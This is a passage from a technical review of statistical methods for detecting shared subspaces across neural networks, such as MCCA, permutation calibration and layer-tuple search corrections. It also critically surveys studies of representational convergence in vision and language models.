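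Held-out correlations between individual pairs of networks also show which networks share a signal. If network B carries the sum of variables from networks A and C, the held-out correlation between A and C is about zero. But testing on held-out data can't correct for a narrow set of inputs, because both halves of the data contain the same coincidences, such as cows nearly always standing on grass.

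### Truncation and ridge

Truncating each layer to fewer dimensions reduces chance agreement. For two layers with 4,096 dimensions and 40,960 inputs, the highest correlation expected by chance is 0.60. Keeping only 400 principal components per layer lowers it to about 0.20. But neither shuffling nor held-out data can recover a signal confined to the discarded components. A truncated analysis can therefore provide evidence that networks share certain directions, but it can't rule out that they share others.

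Ridge regularisation makes the same trade-off more gradually. With a ridge penalty μ, a signal that all M networks carry in a principal component of variance v has eigenvalue λ = Mv/(v + μ). For five networks and μ = 0.1, λ is 4.5 for a signal of variance 1 and 0.45 for one of variance 0.01, whereas both would have λ = 5 without the ridge. In a layer with 100 components of variance 1 and 3,996 of variance 0.01, this ridge cuts the effective number of dimensions from 4,096 to about 450, so chance agreement also falls sharply.

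One way to choose the truncation level or μ is to maximise the held-out correlation. The final score must then be computed on a third set of inputs, because the second was used to make the choice. Reporting the result at several settings shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

Estimates of a layer's dimensionality, which some researchers might prefer to use to set the truncation level, also depend on the sample. Chun and colleagues find that the reciprocal of the usual participation ratio is approximately the reciprocal of the true value plus 1/n, where n is the number of inputs, with a further term if the data include only some of the neurons. A fully recorded layer with a true value of 500 would appear to have about 333 dimensions on 1,000 inputs. Their corrected estimator removes most of this bias.

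### Counting components with the bootstrap

Hasija and colleagues use the bootstrap to estimate how many components are shared and which data sets share them. A bootstrap sample draws n rows at random with replacement, taking the same rows from every data set. This keeps the rows matched, unlike a shuffle, and repeating it shows how much the eigenvalues vary.

They first test the hypothesis that no components are shared, then that only one is, and so on. For s shared components, the statistic is

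T(s) = Σᵢ (λᵢ − 1)², summed over the M eigenvalues that follow the s largest.

This choice assumes that each data set has at least one signal unrelated to all the others, which makes at least M true eigenvalues equal to 1. They compute T(s) on the original data and on 1,000 bootstrap samples. If fewer than 5 per cent of the bootstrap values differ from the original by at least T(s), they reject s and try s + 1. The first s they cannot reject is their estimate.

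To find which data sets share each component, the method applies the same kind of test to the squared length of each data set's block in the eigenvector. This takes M tests per component, one for each data set, while a competing method based on pairs of data sets takes 2^M.

Hasija and colleagues ran 500 trials of each simulation at a range of noise levels. One simulation used 350 samples and four data sets with seven signals each, three of which were common to all four sets. All the methods they compared found the correct number of common signals when noise was low, and theirs was the most accurate when noise was high. Their method also did best at high noise when one signal was common to all four sets, another to three sets and another to two.

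A further simulation used five data sets with four signals each and 250 samples. One signal was common to all five sets, one to four and one to three, each with correlations of 0.7. At low and medium signal strength, the new method found more of the true correlations than the pairwise method, but in heavy noise it also made more false detections. When the noise variance was about 2.5 times the signal's, the new method detected the signal common to all five sets far more often than the others.

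The eigenvalues explain this difference. Noise at that level lowers each correlation from 0.7 to about 0.2, so the three true eigenvalues are about 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4. The chance ceiling from the previous section is 1.55, though it is only a rough guide for so few dimensions. A signal shared by more data sets has a larger eigenvalue, so it is easier to tell apart from chance.

These simulations had at least 50 samples per dimension and at most seven dimensions, so they provide little evidence about layers with thousands of neurons. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the rows and repeats others, which creates more chance agreement than the original data contain. With ten inputs per dimension, this could distort the test considerably. For text, the resampling should draw whole documents.

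### Calibrated scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić turn the permutation null into a correction for any similarity score with a known maximum. They compute the score on the real data and on B shuffled copies, then sort all B + 1 values. At the 5 per cent level with B = 200, the threshold τ is the 191st smallest value. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(s_max − τ), 0),

where s is the real score and s_max its maximum, usually 1. Perfect agreement remains 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0.

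If the networks are unrelated and the rows are exchangeable, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values, so the probability of a calibrated score above zero is at most 5 per cent. This bound holds for any sample size and any distribution of activations. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles and report a p-value, (1 + b)/(B + 1), where b is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one.

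A calibrated score does not estimate the true correlation. With ten inputs per dimension, a signal with a true correlation of 0.5 has a fitted correlation of 0.65, and the threshold is about 0.60. The calibrated score is then (0.65 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.125. For plain CCA with no more inputs than dimensions, the fitted correlation and the threshold are both 1, so the formula gives 0/0 and calibration can't recover any information.

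Their main example of a score that needs calibration is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one network with how similar it is in the other. Its numerator is the sum of squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix. For two unrelated networks whose neurons are uncorrelated and have variance 1, each entry has an expected square of 1/(n − 1), so the expected sum is

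d_x·d_y/(n − 1),

where d_x and d_y are the layer widths. For two layers of 1,000 neurons and 10,001 inputs, this is 100. After CKA's normalisation, the chance score is roughly d/n, or 0.1. Wider networks therefore look more alike on the same inputs even when they are unrelated.

This baseline doesn't apply to CCA because of the whitening. In simulations with unrelated data, Gröger and colleagues found that the mean canonical correlation peaks when d is close to n and then falls in proportion to n/d, which is consistent with averaging over all d correlations when at most n − 1 can be above zero. Projection-weighted CCA stays close to its maximum once d exceeds n, while SVCCA barely changes because it first reduces each layer to a small, fixed number of dimensions. Calibration reduced all these scores to zero for both Gaussian and heavy-tailed data.

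### Convergence after calibration

Gröger and colleagues used the method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that networks become more alike as they grow, even across images and text. As in the original design, they used 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. The ratio d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. For each pairing, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers and calibrated this maximum.

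They then correlated the scores with the language models' performance ranking. A high correlation means that more capable language models are more similar to vision models.

| Similarity score | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Bias-corrected CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours, 10 per input | 0.85 | 0.84 |
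| Shared nearest neighbours, 100 per input | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The first three scores compare the overall geometry of the activations, and their trends largely disappear after calibration. The last two measure how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, and their trends remain. For ten neighbours, the expected overlap by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, whatever the layer width. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close together. Agreement on the exact distances between close neighbours did not remain after calibration.

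Among the CCA variants, they report this comparison only for SVCCA. Because recomputing SVCCA for every shuffle takes a lot of computation, they limited the comparison to 12 language models and four DINOv2 vision models. The calibrated scores did not rise with model scale, but their table of trends has no figure for SVCCA.

All 204 pairings remained significantly more similar than chance at the 5 per cent level, on both the global and the neighbour-based scores. Most p-values were about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. The networks therefore share something, but the global scores give little evidence that they share more as they improve. Agreement on neighbours does not show whether the networks share linear directions, because it does not identify any direction.

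### Untrained networks and raw inputs

Chen and Bonner showed with untrained networks that networks can also agree simply because they process the same inputs. Neither shuffling nor held-out data removes this agreement, because it is real and recurs on new inputs.

Gröger and colleagues also passed the same random inputs through two unrelated, untrained networks. Raw CKA rose with layer width, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. This result does not carry over to CCA. If two random linear layers of 500 neurons each receive the same 100-dimensional inputs, both almost certainly retain all 100 dimensions. CCA then finds 100 correlations of exactly 1, however many inputs there are. With enough inputs, the shuffled correlations are far lower, so all 100 components pass the permutation test.

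One baseline for this effect regresses each consensus column on the raw inputs, such as pixel values, to measure how much of a shared component is a linear function of the image. A stricter version subtracts the part of each network's activations that the pixels predict, then runs MCCA on the remainder. In a language model, subtracting the mean activation for each vocabulary item removes whatever depends on the current token alone, so components that remain shared must involve context.

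The other baseline is the same analysis applied to untrained networks with the same architectures and inputs but independent random weights. If 60 components pass the permutation test in trained networks and 25 pass in untrained ones, the trained networks may share 60 directions, but training did not produce all of them. The excess of 35 is evidence for sharing that is learned and common to the networks.

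The excess doesn't show which components were learned, because training may have replaced some of the original 25. A more direct check is to predict each trained consensus column from the untrained networks' activations on held-out inputs. Columns predicted poorly are better candidates for something learned, since those predicted well were already available before training.

For CCA, trained networks can even share fewer components than random ones, although the trained networks learn the same things. Random layers may preserve nearly all the information in the inputs, while trained classifiers discard details that do not help with their task. It therefore helps to compare the fraction of each network's variance that a shared signal explains before and after training. If that fraction grows from 1 per cent to 40 per cent, training did not create the signal but made all the networks represent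 it more strongly.

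## How does the choice of layers change the result?

MCCA takes one activation matrix per network, but a language model can have dozens of layers, each with its own matrix. A layer tuple is a choice of one layer from each network, and different tuples from the same networks can give very different scores.

Networks of different depth have no natural pairing of layers. For example, Google's language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have 26 and 42 layers, so any one-to-one pairing leaves 16 layers of the larger model unpaired. Even at equal depth, training doesn't force layer 10 of one network to perform the same computation as layer 10 of another, because one network may take two layers to compute what the other computes over five.

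### Five ways to choose layers

| Choice | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal relative depth | Do the networks agree at the same stage of processing? | The stages may not line up |
| Best-matching tuple | Is there any set of layers that agrees strongly? | The search inflates the score |
| One layer fixed in a reference network | Do the other networks carry what this layer carries? | The answer depends on the reference |
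| All layers of each network joined | Does each network carry the signal anywhere? | Many more dimensions |
| Average over tuples | How much do arbitrary layers agree? | Most tuples are poorly matched |

Equal relative depth means taking the layer closest to the same fraction of each network's depth. Half depth gives layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. The layers are chosen before any scores are seen, so the scores need no correction for a search over layers.

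There is good evidence that pairing layers by relative depth is roughly right. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 2,048 web texts. At each layer, they found the ten texts whose activations were most similar to each text's, then counted how many of these nearest neighbours two layers shared. Layers at similar relative depths shared the most neighbours, and Wolfram and Schein report that this pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models.

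Matching layers can lie at different relative depths, and Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence of layers as stretched and squeezed to fit each architecture. In their main example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B (31 per cent of the network's depth) and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (48 per cent) share seven of their ten neighbours for a text about ice climbing, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Layers 30 and 40 of the same models, both at about 95 per cent, share six, but none of Llama's ten neighbours at layer 30 are among its ten at layer 10. Comparing only layers at exactly equal depth could therefore miss some of what the networks share, while ignoring depth would mean comparing layers that represent the inputs quite differently.

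In an average over all tuples of layers, with one layer from each network, the share of tuples whose layers are at similar depths shrinks quickly as networks are added. With two networks of 32 layers, 154 of the 1,024 layer pairs (15 per cent) are at most two layers apart. With five such networks, only 6,362 of about 33.5 million tuples (fewer than one in 5,000) have all five layers within two of each other, so the average gives almost no information about agreement between corresponding layers.

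Fixing one layer in a reference network is useful when researchers understand that layer and want to know whether other networks contain the same information. They can pick the best match in each of the other networks separately, which takes 4 × 32 = 128 comparisons for five networks with 32 layers each. But a signal that the reference layer lacks can't affect which layers they pick, even if the other four networks all share it.

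### Searching 33.5 million tuples

Five networks with 32 layers each have 32⁵ = 33,554,432 possible combinations of one layer per network. At one second per MCCA, trying them all would take 388 days. Choosing the combination with the highest score also biases that score upward, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

Gröger and colleagues prove a bound on this inflation. Suppose that all the chance scores have the same mean μ, and that the probability of exceeding it by t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ measures their spread. The expected value of the highest of N scores is then at most

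μ + Cσ√(log N),

where C is a constant that can be set to 3. The proof starts from the fact that the probability that at least one score exceeds a level is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. It therefore holds whether or not the scores are independent.

M networks with L layers each have N = Lᴹ tuples, so √(log N) = √(M log L). With 32 layers per network, going from two networks to five multiplies the number of comparisons by 32,768 but the bound by only √2.5 ≈ 1.58. An intermediate step of the proof gives a tighter bound on the excess over the mean, σ√(2 log N) + σ/√(2 log N). The table compares this bound with an approximation for independent, normally distributed scores.

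| Networks of 32 layers | Tuples | Bound on the excess | Independent normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 4.0σ | 3.1σ |
| 3 | 32,768 | 4.8σ | 4.0σ |
| 5 | 33.5 million | 6.1σ | 5.4σ |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 8.4σ | 8.0σ |

Real scores are not independent, because neighbouring layers usually have similar activations. Each layer adds its output to what came before, so trying two neighbours is much like trying one of them twice. If the 32 layers of each network fell into eight groups of four nearly identical layers, five networks would have only 8⁵ = 32,768 distinct tuples, and the bound would fall from 6.1σ to 4.8σ. Gröger and colleagues note that such correlations reduce the inflation, but that in typical analyses it still grows with the size of the search.

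How much this matters depends on σ. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and ten independent inputs per dimension, σ is about 0.001 on the squared scale, while the chance ceiling is 0.36. An excess of eight standard deviations adds less than 0.01, so the search causes far less error here than the ratio of dimensions to inputs.

The search distorts the result more when layers differ in their chance level, which breaks the assumption of a common mean. This can happen with SVCCA, which can keep a different number of principal components in each layer. With 10,000 inputs, the chance ceiling is 0.20 for two layers that keep 100 components each and 0.60 for two that keep 1,000 each. A search for the highest first correlation would tend to choose layers with many components, even if they shared nothing.

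### Repeating the search on shuffled data

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that runs the same search on shuffled data, so that the threshold includes the effect of taking a maximum. Their version compares two networks. After each shuffle of one network's inputs, it recomputes the score for every pair of layers and records the highest. The real maximum has to exceed 95 per cent of these shuffled maxima.

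Each shuffle applies the same new order to all layers of a network, which keeps neighbouring layers as similar as they are in the real data. Shuffling each layer separately would make the comparisons look more independent than they are and would usually set the threshold too high.

One test of the method used pairs of synthetic networks made of random numbers, with eight times as many dimensions as inputs. The highest uncorrected CKA score was clearly larger for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two, even though the networks in each pair shared nothing. After the correction, depth made no difference. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest calibrated score did not solve the problem, because taking the highest score is itself a search over layer pairs.

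Their paper covers pairs of layers only, but the argument extends to tuples:

1. Draw a random order of the inputs for each network except the first.
2. Apply each order to all the layers of its network.
3. Repeat the whole search over tuples and record the best score.
4. Do this at least 200 times, and compare the real best score with the results.

For text, the shuffles should move whole documents, as in any other permutation test.

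Searching every combination of layers with 200 shuffles would take more than 200 years at one second per fit. A faster method starts with layers at equal relative depth. It tries all 32 layers of one network while the other four networks' layers stay fixed, keeps the best, and moves on to the next network. One round takes 160 fits, so three rounds on the real data and on each of 200 shuffled copies take 96,480 fits, or about 27 hours. This search may miss the best combination, but the test is still valid because the proof by Gröger and colleagues applies to any summary computed from all the layers, as long as every shuffle goes through the same procedure.

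If chance levels differ between layers, the widest layers determine the threshold, and real sharing in narrower layers may go undetected. One remedy is to convert each tuple's score, in both the real and the shuffled data, to the number of standard deviations above that tuple's shuffled mean before taking the maximum. The maximum of these standardized scores still needs its own threshold.

A result may still be significant when only two of the networks are related. The earlier test of whether a particular network shares the subspace still works if researchers choose the other networks' layers without using that network, and compare the highest R² among its layers with the highest R² among the same layers after each shuffle.

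### Choosing layers on separate inputs

Instead of shuffling, researchers can choose the tuple on one set of documents and score it on another. They can search as many tuples as they like, because a tuple that scored highest by luck on the first set has no advantage on the second. If they also fit the directions on the first set, the held-out correlation between unrelated networks averages zero for every tuple, regardless of layer width.

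Held-out correlation within the first set is a better criterion for choosing layers than fitted correlation, which would again favour layers with many dimensions. One way to compute it is to fit on four fifths of the set's documents and score on the rest. Choosing by fitted correlation would leave the final score valid, but it could select a poor tuple of layers and so make the networks look less alike than they are.

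Using separate inputs for each step takes much less computation than repeating the search hundreds of times on shuffled data, but it leaves fewer inputs per step, so weak signals are easier to miss. It makes more sense when text is plentiful, and shuffling makes more sense when inputs are scarce and the search is small.

### Joining all the layers

Joining the layers of each network side by side removes the need to search over layers. Chen and Bonner did this with their predictor networks. In MCCA, it allows a signal in an early layer of one network to match the same signal in a late layer of another. Because of whitening, a signal present in all 32 layers of a network adds at most 1 to λ, the same limit as if only one layer were used.

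Joining layers makes d much larger. If each layer has 4,096 dimensions, 32 joined layers have 131,072. Chance intersections of five networks then disappear only at 163,840 inputs, compared with 5,120 for single layers. Ten inputs per dimension would require 1.3 million independent inputs. With 40,960 inputs, single layers have a chance ceiling of 0.375 in inter-set correlation, but the joined layers have more dimensions than inputs, so every eigenvalue is 5.

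Whitening makes this worse when neighbouring layers are similar. If two layers differ only by a small update, whitening gives that difference as much weight as everything else. Reducing each layer to its leading principal components before joining the layers helps with both problems, but loses any signals in the discarded components. With 100 components per layer, d is 3,200 and the ceiling for 40,960 inputs falls to 0.33.

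Averaging the activations of a network's layers, instead of joining them, keeps d unchanged, but the layers must have equal width and comparable coordinates. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) averaged layers when comparing language models with vision models, and found about the same agreement as with the best single layer and no consistent improvement.

Other ways of combining layers have done better on some tasks. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) tests whether similarity scores track differences in what models do. One score, ADCKA, combines information across layers. For the language models BERT and SmolLM2, it tracked differences in accuracy better than any other measure in the ReSi benchmark, a collection of tests for similarity scores. For residual vision networks, the more elaborate ways of combining layers gave no further benefit. ADCKA is not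 a form of MCCA, so these results do not show that joining layers would also help MCCA.

### Where agreement is highest

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, found the strongest agreement in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to re-express a layer's activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each pair of layers, they matched every feature in one autoencoder to the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most, using each feature only once. They then applied SVCCA to the weights of the matched features, so the rows of the two tables were features instead of inputs.

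The SVCCA score was highest, at 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger, which are 54 and 45 per cent of the way through their respective models. Other pairs of middle layers scored between 0.64 and 0.71, early layers scored about 0.35, and layer 39 of the larger model scored 0.37 on average. A second score, which compares the distances between features, followed the same pattern but peaked at only 0.22. Son and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues that found the strongest agreement in the middle layers of two small Pythia models.

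Randomly paired features had average scores between 0.005 and 0.034. Nearly all layer pairs scored far above this baseline, so choosing the best pair cannot explain a score of 0.73. But the baseline only tests whether each pair of layers shares anything. It doesn't test whether the middle layers share more than the others, and their higher scores might partly reflect how well the autoencoders work at different depths.

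Another of their measures, the average correlation between the activations of matched features, was instead highest for some early pairs of layers, such as layer 2 of both models, and for a late pair, layers 22 and 39. The late pair reached 0.70, and 0.74 after they removed features for things like punctuation. This may mean that early and late features respond to the same text in both models, while the geometric relations between features agree best in the middle layers.

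Radwan (2026), in *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, found little change with depth in six language models from five families. He compared the 200 leading principal components of each pair of models at equal relative depth, using a score based on CKA and calibrated with 200 row shuffles. The median scores were:

| Relative depth | Text | Calibrated median |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | WikiText-103 (encyclopedia articles) | 0.907 |
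| 1/2 | SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.907 |
| 3/4 | WikiText-103 | 0.886 |

The depths were fixed in advance, so these scores need no correction for searching over layers. They don't show whether agreement peaks in the middle, because the middle layers were tested on different text. The drop of 0.021 from one-quarter to three-quarters depth is small compared with the effect of leaving out one model, which could put the median anywhere from 0.893 to 0.935 in the middle-layer comparison.

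Other studies found the highest agreement outside the middle layers. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, agreement with vision models rises with depth and peaks in later layers. Wolfram and Schein cite a 2020 study of early language models in which the first layers were more similar between models than the later ones. These studies used different models and scores, and one measured agreement with vision models while the other measured agreement between language models. Together, they do not support a general rule that networks share the most in their middle layers.

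Only some of these studies correct for chance. Radwan shuffles the inputs, Son and colleagues use random feature pairs, and Wolfram and Schein test the significance of the depth pattern.

### Why the first and last layers agree

High agreement between the first or last layers of language models can have a simple explanation. The first layers receive the token embeddings, which depend only on token identity. If two models divide text into the same tokens, CCA can therefore find agreement between their embeddings even if the vectors are random.

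Suppose that two models have unrelated random embeddings with 4,096 dimensions, and that a text of one million tokens uses 50,000 vocabulary items equally often. The embeddings behave as if there were only 50,000 inputs, so the highest correlation is about 0.55. Shuffling the tokens separately in each model breaks up the repeated pairs of embeddings and gives a threshold near 0.13, so the correlation of 0.55 passes the test. This correlation reflects a real similarity, because both models encode which token is present, even though neither has learned anything.

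*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) shows this emphasis on words in trained models. It compares 16 models by testing whether pairs of sentences that are far apart in one model are also far apart in another. In the second-to-last layer, agreement was 0.47 when both models received the same sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases, and 0.22 when one received the same words in scrambled order. In the first layer, agreement was nearly as high for scrambled sentences as for intact ones, and higher than for paraphrases. The first layer therefore appears to reflect mainly which words are present, and the effect of word order develops through the middle of the network.

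The last layers can agree because the models have the same task. A language model multiplies its final activation h by a matrix U to get one number per vocabulary item, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. If two models with the same vocabulary give identical probabilities, their logits differ only by a constant for each input. Subtracting the average row of U from every row removes this constant. With Ũ for the result,

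Ũ₁h₁ = Ũ₂h₂, so h₁ = (Ũ₁ᵀŨ₁)⁻¹Ũ₁ᵀŨ₂h₂,

provided that the columns of Ũ₁ are linearly independent. The first model's final activation is then a linear function of the second's, and CCA finds a correlation of 1 for every direction in the first model, even if the two compute their predictions in completely different ways. Real models don't make identical predictions, but training on similar text pushes them in that direction, much as shared random labels did for the memorising networks of Morcos and colleagues.

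Radwan gives three possible reasons why his language models agree more than his vision models: they share the task of next-token prediction, their training text is similar, and text has a simpler structure than images. He does not separate the three. The slightly lower score at three quarters of depth is no evidence that next-token prediction dominates there, but the task could still have a strong effect in the very last layers.

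Both explanations can be tested. For token identity, it is enough to subtract each vocabulary item's mean activation, as in the earlier baseline. For the common task, researchers can regress each network's activations on a separate model's next-token probabilities and run MCCA on the residuals. This second test is strict because it also removes any internal feature that closely tracks the prediction. Middle layers need both tests too, because in networks where each layer adds to the previous activations, information about the current token can persist well beyond the first layer and information about the next token can appear before the last.

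## What shared structure have studies found in trained networks?

Few published studies run MCCA on several trained networks at once. Most studies compare networks in pairs, and some use related methods, such as regression between networks or principal components of joined activations. A literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that applies MCCA or GCCA to three or more separately trained language models, although one may exist. The closest study found was *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. It applies GCCA to the layers of a single model, so it does not measure agreement between models.

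The evidence that a group of trained networks shares a subspace is indirect. Its strength depends on the number of inputs, the choice of layers, and whether the method tracks the same direction across all the networks.

### Labels, width and learning rate

Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that what networks learn affects how similar they become. They trained five convolutional networks on correct labels and five on random labels, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They removed directions with little variance, then used projection-weighted CCA to compare the same layer in every pair of networks. They averaged each filter's activations over the image, so d was the number of filters, between 64 and 512.

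In the early layers, all pairs of networks were about equally similar, probably because every network needs edge detectors. In the later hidden layers, the networks trained on correct labels were clearly more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on correct labels. Even among the networks trained on correct labels, the distances in later layers were well above zero.

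If the comparison used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the widest layers had 98 inputs per dimension and a chance ceiling of 0.20. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, because both had the same layer widths and were given the same images.

The plain mean of the canonical correlations showed the same broad pattern as the weighted score, but only the weighted score showed a rise in similarity in the last two layers of the networks trained on correct labels. This suggests that in those layers the networks concentrated more of their activity in the directions they shared, rather than sharing more directions. That would be a step towards the strong form of universality.

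A second experiment varied network width from a quarter to seven times the standard, again with five networks per group. To keep the comparison fair, Morcos and colleagues used 128 random filters from the last convolutional layer, the number in the narrowest network. Wider networks were more similar to each other, even though this sampling discards more of a wide layer and should make wide networks look less alike.

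Across all pairs of networks, the correlation between CCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggest that similarity could therefore predict accuracy without a validation set. However, wider networks were both more accurate and more similar, so the correlation might be much weaker among networks of the same width.

They also trained 200 networks with the same architecture but different random initializations and learning rates, and compared the eighth layer of every pair. The networks formed five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates, and one cluster was very different from the other four. A set of networks that differ only in their random initialization could therefore appear to share directions that networks trained at another learning rate lack.

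### A small universal core in image networks

Chen and Bonner come closer to a test of whole groups, because they predict the same dimension of one network from each of the others in turn. They scored more than 200,000 dimensions from four sets of networks:

| What differs within the set | Networks | Dimensions scored |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 ResNet-18 networks trained on Tiny ImageNet | 36,596 |
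| Architecture | 19 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers | 149,743 |
| Training task | 9 ResNet-50 networks | 43,132 |
| Random seed, no training | 20 ResNet-18 networks | 9,413 |

In all three trained sets, most dimensions had universality scores near 0, while a small minority had scores near 1. The distribution was similar whether the networks differed in seed, architecture or task. It also changed little across the layers studied, which covered nearly the full depth of each network but excluded the final output. Joining the predictor layers avoided a search for the best one.

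The small number of images is a weakness, but it does not make the high scores suspect. Each regression was fitted on only about 700 images, while the trained ResNet-18 networks have about 1,830 scored dimensions each. With so few images, plain CCA would find perfect correlations between any two of these networks. Chen and Bonner instead score predictions on held-out images, where unrelated networks should score about 0.

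The low scores are harder to interpret because a regression with more predictors than images can miss a real relationship, so some dimensions that look specific to one network may be shared. But the overall pattern remained when Chen and Bonner used regression without a ridge penalty, and when they predicted each dimension from the single best-matching column in the other network.

Principal components with large variance usually had high universality scores, which favours the strong form. But some of the ten largest components had scores as low as those of much smaller components, so variance alone is not enough to identify what networks share.

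To compare the networks with people, Chen and Bonner used functional MRI recordings of eight people who had viewed the same 872 images. They predicted each network dimension from the activity in a person's visual cortex. Almost all the dimensions that brain activity predicted well had high universality scores, meaning that many networks shared them.

They then kept only the five or ten most universal dimensions of each network and compared the networks with the brain again. They used representational similarity analysis, which tests whether pairs of images that are far apart in a network are also far apart in the brain. The scores hardly fell, and in the three trained sets they rose slightly. Ten dimensions are enough to reproduce this measure of similarity to the brain. But the measure depends mostly on large differences between images, so the remaining dimensions may still be useful to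 the network or present in the brain.

The universal dimensions of untrained networks were much less similar to brain activity and mainly reflected simple properties, such as gradual changes in brightness across the image. In the layer before the output of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped images by content, such as people, animals, food and sports. Distances between images in a two-dimensional map of these dimensions correlated at 0.35 with distances between the images' captions. The correlation was 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions and 0.03 for the most universal dimensions of untrained networks. Training therefore seems to have produced at least part of the universal core.

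In a preliminary test, Chen and Bonner compared four networks trained on different image collections, including ones of objects, complex scenes, faces and places. These networks also shared a subset of dimensions, but four networks are too few to show how much the training images matter.

### Sixteen directions in 14 vision encoders

Radwan makes the more ambitious claim, in a single-author 2026 preprint, that 14 vision encoders, which turn images into lists of features, converge on the same 16-dimensional structure. Twelve learned to classify images, to match different views of an image, or to match images with captions. The other two learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

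His method takes each encoder's features from the layer before the output, scales every feature to the same variance, joins the features of all the encoders and computes the leading principal components. Unlike MCCA, it does not fully whiten each encoder's features, and encoders with more features have more influence. ResNet-50 supplies 2,048 (35 per cent) of the 5,888 features in his main comparison of five encoders. Removing it lowered the main score more than removing any other encoder, but only from 0.679 to 0.647.

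That score compares kinds of images rather than encoders. Radwan used the same five encoders to compute the 16 components separately for photographs, medical scans, satellite images and microscope images. He then used CKA on 1,000 images of each kind to test whether the components from one kind described another kind in the same way. The median was 0.679, compared with 0.19 for random 16-dimensional subspaces and 0.263 for components computed from pixels. Adding sketches, depth maps, thermal images and pictures of galaxies lowered the median to 0.604.

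The number 16 is a choice, not a finding. The median rises steadily with the number of components K:

| K | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median agreement | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Radwan interprets this rise in two ways. In one passage, he concludes that the shared subspace has more than 16 dimensions. In another, he reports an effective rank of only about 3.5 and attributes the rise to noise around a small core. He computes the 3.5 from the spectrum of similarities between encoders, whereas the joined features have an effective rank of 60 to 300. The 3.5 is therefore not a count of shared components in the MCCA sense. Comparing each K with random subspaces of the same size would help decide between the two interpretations.

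In Radwan's measurements, the 16 directions also differ between kinds of image. The principal angles between the subspaces have a mean cosine of only 0.109, compared with 0.022 for random subspaces. The CKA score can still be high because many of the features are correlated, so two very different sets of weights can produce similar values. The result is evidence that these encoders organise different kinds of images in similar ways, but not that they use the same 16 directions for each kind.

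A separate analysis compares the encoders with each other, using 13,394 photographs and the shuffle-based calibration of Gröger and colleagues. The twelve encoders that did not learn by filling in missing parts of images had a mean pairwise score of 0.865. The other two scored 0.116 with each other, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all 14 converge. Radwan emphasises that the first group's agreement is 7.4 times higher, but the lower score comes from a single pair of encoders, and the ratio fell to 1.22 on other kinds of images. The calibrated scores barely changed as the number of photographs grew from 1,000 to the full set.

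The structure appears to develop early in training. In a ResNet-50 trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), similarity to the shared components rose from 0.14 to 0.58 in the first five epochs and then stopped rising. The network's accuracy continued to improve after that, from 46 to 76 per cent. A vision transformer and a network trained to match images with text took longer, needing 10 epochs to reach 90 per cent of their final similarity, and a transformer trained without labels needed 25.

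The shared structure does not extend to sound. Components computed jointly from an image encoder and an audio encoder did not exceed the level expected by chance. Audio encoders have an effective rank of 3.56, almost the same as vision encoders, so encoders can have similar effective ranks without sharing the same dimensions. Radwan also found a median score of 0.04 between vision and language models, and less than 0.02 between either kind and models of DNA or protein sequences.

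### Agreement between whole layers of language models

Radwan's six language models, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Pythia families, agree more closely with one another than his vision encoders do. To compare their middle layers, he gave each model 5,000 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. The 15 pairwise scores had a median of 0.907 and ranged from 0.834 to 0.978, and every pair scored above chance.

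With 25 sentences for each of the 200 principal components, even CCA would have a chance ceiling of only 0.39, so the sample is large enough to detect strong agreement. Radwan compared the trained models with randomly initialised ones and found a median score of 0.041 and a maximum of 0.544. This baseline does not measure how much untrained models agree with one another, which is needed to separate learned sharing from sharing due to the inputs.

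The type of training affected the result. Four models from the BERT family, which learn to fill in hidden words, had a median score of 0.815 with one another, but only 0.390 with models that predict the next word.

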